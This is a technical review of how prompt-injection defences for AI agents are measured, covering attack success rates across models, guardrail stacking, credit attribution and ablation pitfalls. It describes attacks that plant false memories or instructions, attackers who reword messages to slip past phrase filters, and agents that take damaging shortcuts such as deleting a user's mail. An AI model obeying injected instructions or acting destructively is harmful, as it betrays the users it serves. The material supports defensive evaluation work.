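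In longer tests, the extra steps seem to matter more for some models than for others. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on whole tasks. In 77 of its attacks, early sessions plant something, such as a false memory or a malicious add-on, and a later, harmless-looking request triggers it. These attacks led to an unsafe outcome 62% of the time for Qwen3.5-397B, compared with 41% for ordinary malicious requests. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two rates were similar, at 25% and 28%. The two sets contain different tasks, so this is only a rough comparison.

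### Running whole tasks in one harness

AgentCanary has 496 basic tasks. Each runs in a disposable container with its own files, inbox, web pages and bank accounts. The mail and banking services are working imitations, so a tool call actually changes a file or moves pretend money. Li and colleagues argue that made-up tool replies hide failures that depend on what earlier calls changed. Their approach is a good compromise between running the agent on real systems and merely recording its calls, though it takes far more work than b3's snapshots or a log.

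Claude Opus 4.6 judges the full record of each run, scoring whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the threat and, where it applies, whether the agent finished the user's legitimate task. The scores for harm and recognition often diverge. When attackers planted instructions in content the agent read, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unsafe outcomes in only 3% to 4% of tasks, but the judge credited it with recognising the threat in just 3% to 11%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's safety is accidental and brittle. They may be right, but recognition scores could also be low because a model that treats an email purely as something to summarise has no particular reason to mention the instructions inside it.

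Li and colleagues held the harness fixed by running their main tests in OpenClaw without extra defences. OpenClaw has its own protections, as Han's results showed, so the scores reflect the model together with those protections. To test the effect of the harness, they also ran eight open models in two others. The average scores were nearly identical, at 51.8 in OpenClaw, 50.4 in Hermes and 52.3 in NanoClaw, on a scale where 100 is best. Individual models' scores varied much more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 59.0 in OpenClaw to 43.8 in Hermes, while GLM-5 rose from 62.3 in OpenClaw to 71.7 in Hermes. A buyer comparing these two models would see a gap of about 3 points in OpenClaw and 28 in Hermes.

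Part of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's drop came from Hermes's stricter tool permissions, which left more of its runs incomplete. The overall score includes usefulness, so some of the 15 points may have little to do with security. Still, a comparison that uses a single harness is fair only for that harness.

### Failures with no attacker

In 55 of AgentCanary's tasks, nobody attacks the agent. The user makes an ordinary request involving email, files, databases or similar systems, but an obvious shortcut would do damage. For example, the request may leave its target unclear or call for a step that the agent can't undo. A safe agent would look more closely, narrow what it does, ask the user or decline the risky part. An agent that takes the shortcut fails in the way Summer Yue described after OpenClaw deleted her mail.

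Claude Opus 4.6 did best but still had an unsafe outcome in 20.0% of these tasks, followed by GLM-5 at 29.1% and GPT-5.4 at 30.9%. The other nine models were between 34.5% and 61.8%. With 55 tasks, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 differ by only one task, so only the larger gaps mean much. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge, which is not ideal, although Li and colleagues say they chose it because it agreed best with people in a small pilot.

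These are high rates for models that resist planted instructions well. GPT-5.4 had unsafe outcomes in at most 1.1% of AgentCanary's tasks with instructions planted in otherwise normal content. Li and colleagues designed the 55 tasks to be difficult, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents cause damage in everyday use. But they are good evidence that a low attack success rate doesn't imply careful behaviour in general. An injection detector would not help with these failures, because the tasks contain no injection.

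The true rate of bad decisions may be somewhat higher than the reported rate. For these tasks, the judge scores only whether harm occurred, so it would probably count a mistake as safe if a permission error stopped it.

### Published results with and without safeguards

Developers can switch off their own safeguards, and Anthropic publishes results with and without them in its system cards, which describe how it tested each new model. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is an early example. VentureBeat reported from its card that when the model was operating a graphical desktop without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

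The 200-attempt figures are most likely the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. They match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests had 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards' apparent 21-point benefit is a difference of three scenarios.

The success rate for a single attempt is not enough to predict the success rate over repeated attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 17.8%, that is 86% after ten attempts and practically 100% after 200. In fact, at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded in only 78.6% of scenarios, because attacks worked easily in some scenarios and failed every time in others. An evaluator therefore needs both numbers. The rate per attempt matters more when an attacker gets one chance, as with a single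 email, and the rate per scenario matters more when the attacker can keep trying.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from mid-2026, gives both. The table below shows the success rate per attempt, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All four models had extended thinking on.

| | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no safeguards | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) |
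| Coding, probes on | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.41% (11 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use, no safeguards | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) |
| Computer use, probes on | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser, no safeguards | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
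| Browser, auto mode on | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

In the coding and computer use tests, Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attack attempts per scenario. The safeguards were probes that scan what tools return. Professional testers made ten attempts per browser scenario, where the safeguard was auto mode, which combines such probes with a judge. Anthropic chose browser scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack, to avoid counting attacks that never took place. The three groups of rows use different attackers and safeguards, so comparisons within a group are much more reliable than comparisons between groups.

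The browser results are the clearest illustration of why model-only results matter. With auto mode on, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 both have a perfect record. Without it, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 therefore depends on its safeguards far more. (Even the perfect record is compatible with a small true rate, which a later section calculates.)

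These results may not matter to someone who uses the models in Claude Cowork, because Cowork always runs at least the probes. Anthropic removed them only for the test. But a company that builds its own browser agent on Mythos 5 without such safeguards should expect a rate closer to the 29.7%.

The measured effect of the probes also depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. For Opus 4.8 in computer use, the probes cut the success rate per attempt by 28%, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 7 to 8. For Mythos 5 in coding, that number rose from 8 to 11. Chance probably explains these increases, since successes are rare and one in 200 attempts is enough to count a scenario as broken. For Opus 5 in computer use without safeguards, the 0.54% success rate comes to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All of them were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about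 7.5% of attempts succeeded.

Extended thinking had no consistent effect. Without safeguards, it lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. This limits how far b3's finding about reasoning applies.

The rates may be too low for two reasons. Shade's coding attacker had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones, so it may have missed weaknesses that only the new models have. Anthropic also doesn't state whether the attackers could practise against the probes, and such practice might raise the rates in the rows with safeguards. The rates may also be too high. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't know the exact scenario and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

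Opus 5 doesn't appear to get its low rates by refusing to work. In a separate test of security-related coding requests, also without added safeguards, it refused 89% of the malicious requests and completed 99.8% of the legitimate or possibly legitimate ones. Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the malicious requests, 92%, but completed only 92% of the others. Some of Sonnet 5's resistance to attacks might therefore come from general caution.

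### Safeguards that a tester cannot switch off

Outside testers usually reach a commercial model through its public endpoint, the address where customers' software sends requests. Their tests therefore include any safeguards the provider runs there, whether or not the testers know about them.

Anthropic's Fable models show how much an endpoint can add to the model behind it. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newest version, released in November. When the first of these models came out in June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that Fable 5 would pass queries on some topics to the older Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A tester who attacks Fable 5 may therefore get some answers from Opus 4.8.

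That switch is at least visible to users, but another safeguard was initially hidden. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's plan to limit the model's help with building frontier AI systems without telling the user, by methods such as rewriting the prompt or steering the model's internal activations. After heavy criticism, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours. The safeguard was unrelated to prompt injection, but an outside tester would have had no direct way of knowing it was there.

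Closed models did better overall than open ones in b3, but Bazinska and colleagues warn that providers often add guardrails to closed models, while the open models were tested directly. Where closed models had guardrails, b3 compares their whole-system results with model-only results for open models, which probably makes the closed models look more secure than they are on their own.

The same problem affects the comparison between companies in the Opus 5 card, but there it puts Anthropic, which published the card, at a disadvantage. Gray Swan built the benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and two government institutes, following the public competition described in the previous section. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which they selected because the attacks worked across many models. Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards but tested other companies' models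 on their public endpoints, which it notes "may or may not include additional safeguards".

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT 5.6 Sol. Anthropic also tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but says the Gemini result isn't directly comparable, because people had developed some of the attacks against that model.

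If the rivals' endpoints had safeguards that stopped some injections, the table would understate how vulnerable the rivals' models are on their own, and so understate Claude's lead in model-only security. By Anthropic's own figures, probes cut the success rate of coding attacks on Opus 4.8 by about 70%, so a rival with equally good hidden protection could be more than three times as vulnerable without it. If the rivals had no such safeguards, the table is a fair comparison in this respect. Either way, the unequal treatment is unlikely to explain why Claude came first.

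The table is less useful for choosing between finished products, because Anthropic's products add safeguards that the Claude rows leave out. It is also a poor guide to which company leads now, because Anthropic has replaced its top model twice since then. A commentary on the September release, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that resistance to planted instructions improved again.

A hidden safeguard could make a model look worse if it hands requests to an older model, which may be easier to attack. In Anthropic's coding tests without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about 16 times as often as attacks on Mythos 5. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful break in the September card's attack tests ran on the fallback model. Similarly, in Anthropic's general tests of Opus 5's behaviour, the model scored slightly worse on some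 measures with fallback to Opus 4.8 than it did alone. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing harm.

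## How can credit be divided between the agent and its defences?

An attack on the email assistant succeeds only if the agent complies and the external defences then fail to stop it. The attack success rate is therefore the product of two probabilities:

P(attack succeeds) = P(agent complies) × P(defences miss | agent complies).

The vertical bar means "given that". In Han's experiment, for example, the product is 36.1% × 74.8% = 27.0%.

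The second factor is the defences' miss rate on the things this particular agent does once an attack has worked on it. This differs from a guardrail's miss rate on a standard collection of attacks, because the agent would have resisted many of those attacks anyway. If the guardrail filters incoming text, the evaluator also has to replay the blocked attacks without the filter to learn which ones would have worked on the agent.

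The formula also assumes that the defences don't change the agent's behaviour. Han's warning labels changed it, and so did blocks that led the agent to try another route. In such cases, a compliance rate measured without the defences is the wrong input for the formula.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator runs the same 100 attacks on a weak model and on one hardened by extra security training. The evaluator tests each model with and without a guardrail that checks tool calls.

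| | Attack success without guardrail | Attack success with guardrail | Points removed by guardrail | Share of failures the guardrail misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 40% | 8% | 32 | 20% |
| Hardened model | 10% | 4% | 6 | 40% |

The guardrail looks excellent on the weak model and mediocre on the hardened one. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the hardened model made only 10 mistakes for the guardrail to catch. But the guardrail also caught a smaller share of them. An evaluator who measured its 20% miss rate on the weak model and applied it to the hardened model would predict an attack success rate of 10% × 20% = 2%, which is half the true rate.

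This can happen with a perfectly consistent guardrail. Say that 32 of the 40 attacks that fool the weak model are crude and 8 are subtle, and that the guardrail catches every crude attack and no subtle ones. The extra training stops 26 of the crude attacks and 4 of the subtle ones, so 6 crude and 4 subtle attacks still fool the hardened model. The guardrail catches the 6 and misses the 4. Most of what the model learned to resist was what the guardrail would have caught anyway. (Real guardrails also help some models much more than others, which the next section covers.)

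### Why miss rates often don't multiply

Engineers who build backup systems have long known about this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied their field's standard formula to two intrusion detectors, *A* and *B*, that watch the same network:

P(both miss) = *Q*_A × *Q*_B + cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B).

Here *θ*_A(*x*) is the chance that detector *A* misses attack *x*, and *Q*_A is its average over all attacks. The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the two detectors tend to miss the same attacks. The chance that both miss equals the product of their average miss rates only when the covariance is zero. Littlewood and Strigini write that claims of independent failure are "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct". The covariance can also be negative, which is better than independence, if the designer picks defences that tend to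 miss different attacks.

The same formula works for a model and a guardrail if the model's compliance with an attack counts as a miss. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each defence separately for each type of attack, because the covariance within a type may be close to zero. This method gives the right answer in the invented example. The hardened model falls for 6 crude attacks and 4 subtle ones. The guardrail catches all 6 crude attacks but misses all 4 subtle ones, so the predicted success rate is 4%.

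The size of the overlap in practice depends on how similar the defences are. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested guardrails on 560 agent actions they should have blocked. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. If they failed independently, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, and the measured figure was 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if they failed independently, but the measured figure was 5.2%. Using judges from different companies helped little, if at all.

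Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers, *n* = ln *P* / ln *g*, where *P* is the share of actions that every layer misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of an independent layer. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to about 2 independent layers.

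An agent's model and a judge model may well overlap in the same way, since both are language models reading similar text. Yang didn't test this, because the guardrails judged actions that no agent had produced during the study. The study also had no adaptive attacker. A defence can fail independently and still perform poorly, as the fixed rules did when they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud systems, which they had not been written to cover.

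Yang also found that a guardrail's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to other guardrails. An extra pack of cloud rules cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human reviewer as misses), but caught none of the actions that a group of three judges had missed. Counting referrals differently can greatly change a miss rate. One judge missed 1.4% of the actions if every referral counts as stopping the action and 9.8% if none does, so its apparent quality depended mostly on a reviewer who wasn't part of the test.

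Even a careful calculation from separate tests can be too optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked several safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open model, first one at a time and then together. They counted the harmful requests that had got past all six safeguards in the separate tests, a method that doesn't assume the safeguards fail independently. The count came to 47%, but 57% got through when they attacked all six together. False alarms also increased. A stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, although only 60% had been refused by any of them alone. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, and in combination they caused refusals that none of them caused alone.

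The percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the reason for the gap applies generally. An attacker who faces the whole system can search for an attack that gets past every part of it, and testing each part separately cannot measure how likely that search is to succeed.

### Measuring the interaction

The invented example contains an interaction, because the guardrail's effect depends on the model. Its size depends on whether one adds effects or multiplies them. Medical researchers have the same choice when they test two drugs together, and Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli (2024), in *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction*, give a formula for treatments that both reduce a risk. Let *R*₀₀ be the attack success rate with neither protection, *R*₁₀ the rate with hardening only, *R*₀₁ the rate with the guardrail only, and *R*₁₁ the rate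 with both. The additive interaction is

(*R*₀₀ − *R*₁₁) − (*R*₀₀ − *R*₁₀) − (*R*₀₀ − *R*₀₁) = 36 − 30 − 32 = −26 points.

Together, the protections prevent 26 fewer attacks per hundred than the sum of their separate effects. On the multiplicative scale, the interaction compares the remaining share of risk with the product of the separate shares:

(*R*₁₁/*R*₀₀) / [(*R*₁₀/*R*₀₀) × (*R*₀₁/*R*₀₀)] = 0.10 / (0.25 × 0.20) = 2.

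A value of 1 would mean no interaction, so twice as many attacks get through as independence predicts.

The −26-point interaction is much less serious than it looks, because 24 of those points arise just from the fact that the same attack can't be stopped twice. The separate effects of the two protections add up to 62 points, but there were only 40 points of risk to remove. If the protections had worked independently, with a final rate of 2%, the additive interaction would still have been −24 points. Only the other 2 points come from the guardrail being worse at catching the hardened model's mistakes.

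Nova and colleagues note that guidelines suggest reporting both scales, and that the additive one is more useful for deciding where to spend resources. The same seems true here, since a company deciding whether to pay for the guardrail needs to know that it prevents 6 attacks in 100 on the model it uses. The multiplicative scale is better for diagnosing whether the two protections share a weakness.

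Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring the effect of a single defence. If each of the four conditions in the example used its own 100 attacks, the 95% confidence interval around the factor of 2 would run from about 0.5 to 7.6, so the evaluator couldn't rule out independence. Running the same 100 attacks in all four conditions, as in the example, narrows the interval to about 1.1 to 3.7.

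### Splitting 36 points

Hardening and the guardrail together cut the attack success rate from 40% to 4%. One way to divide these 36 percentage points is to add the protections one at a time. If hardening comes first, it removes 30 points and the guardrail removes the other 6. If the guardrail comes first, it removes 32 and hardening removes the other 4.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over every possible order. Hardening gets (30 + 4) / 2 = 17 points and the guardrail gets (32 + 6) / 2 = 19. With *n* protections, the share of protection *i* is

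*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other protections, |*S*| is the number of protections in that set, and *v* is the reduction in attack success that a set achieves. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

*Compositional RL* (2026), which uses Shapley values to credit language models that work together, lists four properties that only this method has in combination. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the result gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each member's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. These are sensible requirements for a fair division, but meeting them doesn't make a division the true one.

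Of the 36 invented attacks that the two protections stop, only the guardrail can stop 6, only hardening can stop 4, and either can stop the other 26. The Shapley value credits each protection with the attacks that only it can stop, plus half of the 26. No experiment could show that an even split is correct, because if either protection is removed, the other still stops all 26.

The logs don't show how to divide the credit either, because the result depends on the order in which the components act. With a guardrail that checks tool calls, the hardened model refuses all 26 attacks before the guardrail has anything to check, so the model would get credit for all of them in a count like Han's. If the guardrail had caught the same attacks by filtering incoming email, it would get credit for all 26, even though the two systems are equally secure.

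For most decisions, a specific comparison is more useful than a share of the credit. Removing the guardrail from the full system would let through 6 more attacks per hundred, and going back to the weak model would let through 4 more. A company that has neither protection and can afford only one should compare the 30 attacks per hundred that the stronger model would stop on its own with the 32 that the guardrail would stop. The Shapley values of 17 and 19 don't give any of these figures. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, make a similar point about choosing attacks for safety-training data. They calculate Shapley values for each kind of attack but search for the best combination separately, because the attacks with the highest individual values don't necessarily make the best set.

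Each added protection also doubles the number of combinations that must be tested to calculate Shapley values, so ten protections need 1,024 tests. Zhou and colleagues test only a sample of the combinations and fit a model to predict the results for the rest.

### What it means to switch a defence off

All of this arithmetic depends on "without the guardrail" having a clear meaning. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* that it may not have one when the guardrail is one stage of a larger defence. They studied BARBICAN, a gateway their own research group had built to screen text for prompt injection before an agent's tools run.

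BARBICAN works in stages. Fixed rules look for known signs of an attack, and a semantic stage scores each input by its similarity to known kinds of attack. Borderline inputs go to an arbitrator, a small neural classifier that labels them malicious or benign. The gateway is fail-closed, so it blocks any input that remains unresolved. On 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, BARBICAN caught 80.7% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 4.2% of the harmless prompts. The arbitrator received 7,453 of the prompts.

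Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared four kinds of change to the arbitrator to find out how much it contributed. Deletion switches the arbitrator off. Substitution leaves it in place but overwrites its output with a constant, either "malicious" or "benign". Repair fixes a fault in it, and a transplant replaces it with a different classifier.

| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
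| Deletion, with its inputs treated as malicious | 12 |
| Deletion, with its inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Deletion, with its inputs allowed to continue | 674 |
| Substitution, always "malicious" | 12 |
| Substitution, always "benign" | 140 |
| Repair | 55 |
| Transplant of a stronger classifier | 16 |

The three deletions are all reasonable ways to turn the arbitrator off, but their results differ by a factor of 56 because each handles the 7,453 prompts that the arbitrator would have judged differently. BARBICAN's own fallback for a missing arbitrator treats them as malicious. A literal fail-closed reading leaves them unresolved, which blocks most of them. The switch used in the main deletion test let them continue as if an earlier stage had allowed them. A later check blocked 6,767 of them, but 686 got through, compared with 12 when the arbitrator was on.

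An ordinary ablation table would report that last result and credit the arbitrator with 673 detected attacks, most of which came from the rule that blocks unresolved prompts. That rule stopped applying when the arbitrator was deleted. Substitution avoids this problem because it changes only the arbitrator's answers and leaves the surrounding rules in place. Those answers mattered for only 12 + 140 = 152 prompts.

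### The limit on what a better classifier can do

The figure of 152 is a hard limit because of how BARBICAN handles the arbitrator's answers. If the answer is "malicious", the gateway blocks the prompt. If it is "benign", the gateway releases the prompt only when a further rule permits it, and otherwise blocks it. Any two arbitrators can therefore produce different outcomes only for the set of prompts, *A*, that a "benign" answer could release.

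The set also limits how many correct decisions a better arbitrator can add. A real classifier can improve on one that always answers "malicious" only by releasing harmless prompts, so its gain is at most the number of harmless prompts in *A*. In BARBICAN, all 152 prompts in *A* were attacks, so even a perfect classifier could do no better than one that always answered "malicious". The arbitrator also received 237 harmless prompts that a good classifier should have released, but the release rule let none of them through.

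This reasoning assumes that the release rule depends only on whether the answer is "malicious" or "benign", that the arbitrator doesn't affect prompts it never receives, and that one prompt doesn't change how the gateway handles later ones. BARBICAN has one rule that violates the last assumption, but it almost never applied.

Repairing the arbitrator shows the limit in practice. A misconfigured tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for a model, had garbled the arbitrator's input. After the fix, the arbitrator's score for distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts rose from 0.39, which is worse than chance, to 0.86. But the gateway as a whole got slightly worse, with 48 decisions changing from right to wrong and only 7 from wrong to right. This happened because the repaired arbitrator answered "benign" more often, and attacks were the only prompts that those answers could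 release.

A stronger classifier barely helped either. Prompt Guard 2, a publicly available injection detector, scored 0.92 on the arbitrator's prompts and correctly labelled 202 of the harmless ones, but BARBICAN released none of them. Only 16 decisions changed, 12 for the better and 4 for the worse, which could be due to chance. Putting the same classifier in the semantic stage instead changed 1,015 decisions, and the gateway both caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. The semantic stage helps decide which prompts go to the arbitrator, so its scores had far more influence on the outcome.

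The arbitrator's influence also changed during BARBICAN's development. In an earlier version, the arbitrator could release 3,309 harmless prompts by answering "benign", and the tokenizer fault raised the false alarm rate from 43% to 65%. The same fault had almost no visible effect once other parts of the gateway had changed.

A late stage had more effect in another gateway that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated, this one made of public classifiers. About half of the prompts reaching its second classifier were attacks, and many of the harmless ones could be released. The second classifier made 519 more correct decisions than the better of the two constant answers, and deletion and substitution gave results of similar size. The problem arises when earlier stages send a classifier almost nothing but attacks, or when most of its answers have no effect under later rules.

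Their detailed measurements come from a single gateway, which they built themselves. But the method that gave misleading results in BARBICAN is common. They surveyed evaluations of 19 layered defences, and 16 measured contributions by removing or isolating components. Only one stated what happened to the inputs of a deleted stage, and none substituted a constant answer. The survey was not exhaustive, but it suggests that many published claims about which layer provides the protection are hard to interpret.

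### An agent that always complies, or always refuses

An evaluator could apply the same idea to the agent by leaving the defences running and replacing the agent with one that always complies with the attacker, then with one that always refuses. This goes beyond what Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested, because BARBICAN only classifies prompts, but the comparison would still be informative.

The always-refusing agent should have an attack success rate of zero. If it doesn't, the scoring is wrong or the attack can do harm without the agent's help, for example because the harness acts on a message before the model replies.

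Testing the always-complying agent shows how many attacks the defences stop by themselves. Suppose that in the invented example, 30 of the 100 attacks succeed against this agent with the guardrail on. The model's judgement can affect only those 30, just as BARBICAN's arbitrator could affect only 152 prompts. Of those 30, 8 succeed against the weak model and 4 against the hardened model. The two models differ by 30 attacks when tested alone, but by only 4 behind the guardrail. If no attacks succeeded against the always-complying agent, a 0% attack success rate against a real model behind the same defences would be no evidence that the model was secure.

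Testing with the always-complying agent does not give the conditional miss rate in the formula at the start of this section. The guardrail misses 30% of what that agent attempts, but 20% of the weak model's failures and 40% of the hardened model's. The 30% is an average over all the attacks, including many that a real model would resist. Yang's tests have the same limitation, because they assume that an attacker already controls the agent, and they send its proposed actions straight to the guardrails.

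Building an agent that always complies is also harder than making a classifier always answer "benign". There are many ways to forward a private file, and the guardrail may catch some and miss others. A simple script that stops after one forwarding call would make the defences look stronger than a capable model would if it tried again after each block. The limit of 30 attacks therefore holds only for agents that are no better at getting past the guardrail than the one in the test. BARBICAN's limit is firmer because its arbitrator gives one of two answers about each prompt, while an agent's actions affect what the defences face next.

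The division of credit also depends on which agent the hardened model is compared with. If the baseline is an agent that always complies, all 100 attacks succeed without a guardrail. The hardened model alone cuts this to 10, the guardrail alone cuts it to 30, and the two together cut it to 4. The Shapley values are then (90 + 26) / 2 = 58 points for the model and (70 + 6) / 2 = 38 for the guardrail, compared with 17 and 19 in the earlier calculation. The model's 17 points are credit for the extra training that turned the weak model into the hardened one, while its 58 points also include credit for the attacks that even the weak model would have resisted.

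## Does the same guardrail protect every model equally?

The guardrail in the invented example caught a smaller share of the hardened model's failures than of the weak model's. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real guardrail whose value varies in a similar way. It checks text passing between users, tools, stored memory and several cooperating models. It compares each sentence with 20 known attack phrases and blocks the text if any sentence is too close in meaning. It doesn't use the agent's model, so the same text always gets the same result.

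The gate's benefit still differed widely between models. When the attack was in the user's prompt, the gate cut the attack success rate from 80% to 3% for Qwen3-4B and from 77% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-5, which was already behind a filter from Microsoft's Azure cloud, the rate fell from 33% to 17%, but with 30 attacks per test that drop could be due to chance. When the attack was in a tool's output, the gate blocked all 30 attempts on each of five models. But without the gate, no attacks had succeeded on four of those models, and only two had succeeded on the fifth.

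In a combined set of 90 tool and memory attacks, Llama handled every one safely by itself. With the gate on, the gate stopped all 90. The system was exactly as secure as before on these attacks, but a log of what stopped each attack would have moved all the credit from the model to the gate. (Attacks reworded to avoid the listed phrases succeeded 57% to 67% of the time without the gate, and the gate hardly changed that.)

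Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *NRT-Bench* that the same set of guardrails made attacks less successful against one model and slightly more successful against another.

### A simulated control room

NRT-Bench puts five agents, all running on the same model, in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant. A senior reactor operator has final command, a reactor operator and a turbine operator run the two sides of the plant, a field operator does minor jobs, and a safety advisor reviews decisions.

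The attacker, another language model, can pose as an outsider, a manager or maintenance worker, a supplier, or an auxiliary agent that the operators consult. It sends up to ten messages per session and, after each one, receives a short summary of what happened, including which guardrail, if any, blocked the message.

The simulator tracks six safety functions, such as removing heat from the core and keeping the containment intact. An attack succeeds if the plant loses any of them, so the headline result doesn't depend on using a language model to judge whether a reply was harmful.

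Ten optional guardrails stand between the attacker and the plant. Some check a sender's signature or role. Others require a second person's agreement or a citation of plant procedure before certain actions, limit how many messages a sender can send, or prevent anyone from silencing critical alarms. (The tenth is really the setting that turns on the other nine.)

The model still has some protection when all ten guardrails are switched off. A fixed classifier assigns every action a level of authority and forbids the most dangerous ones, and high-impact actions still need approval from a simulated human console. Lee and colleagues call the result the team's intrinsic robustness, but it still includes the effects of the classifier and the console.

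### Ten guardrails around two models

The main experiment varies three conditions. The plant starts either in normal operation or with a small coolant leak, the guardrails are all off or all on, and the advisor is absent or present. Lee and colleagues ran 72 sessions with GPT-5.4-mini and 72 with Claude Haiku 4.5 in each of the eight combinations, or cells, though simulator errors spoiled a few sessions. The table shows how turning the guardrails on changed the attack success rate.

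| | GPT-5.4-mini | Change | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, advisor present | 18.1% → 1.4% | −16.7 | 33.3% → 43.1% | +9.8 |
| Normal operation, no advisor | 26.4% → 20.8% | −5.6 | 38.2% → 33.3% | −4.9 |
| Coolant leak, advisor present | 40.3% → 29.2% | −11.1 | 33.3% → 33.3% | 0 |
| Coolant leak, no advisor | 23.6% → 29.2% | +5.6 | 40.8% → 44.4% | +3.6 |

On average, the guardrails lowered the rate for GPT-5.4-mini by 6.9 points and raised it for Claude Haiku 4.5 by 2.1. (The paper's text attributes the 11.1-point drop to the condition without an advisor, but its own cell values show a rise there.)

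With every defence on in normal operation, attacks succeeded in 1 of 72 sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 31 of 72 against Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap is too large to be due to chance. A company that tested these defences on the first model and then switched to the second would have greatly overestimated how well they worked.

The evidence that the guardrails made Claude Haiku 4.5 less secure is much weaker. The 2.1-point rise has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, and even the 9.8-point rise reflects an increase from only 24 sessions to 31. The two models' average effects differ by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the averages don't firmly establish that the guardrails helped one model more than the other. The first row of the table suggests that they did, but it is the most extreme of four rows, and each model ran with a single random seed. Lee and colleagues want repeated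 runs before anyone relies on the size of that effect.

They suggest that the guardrails act only on recognisable structures, such as a formal action request, a cited procedure or an escalation. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have put more of its harmful decisions into ordinary prose, which the guardrails would not check. This is plausible, but it would explain only why the guardrails had no effect, not why attacks succeeded more often with them. Feedback to the attacker might explain the increase, since an attacker who learns which guardrail blocked a message can write the next one to avoid it.

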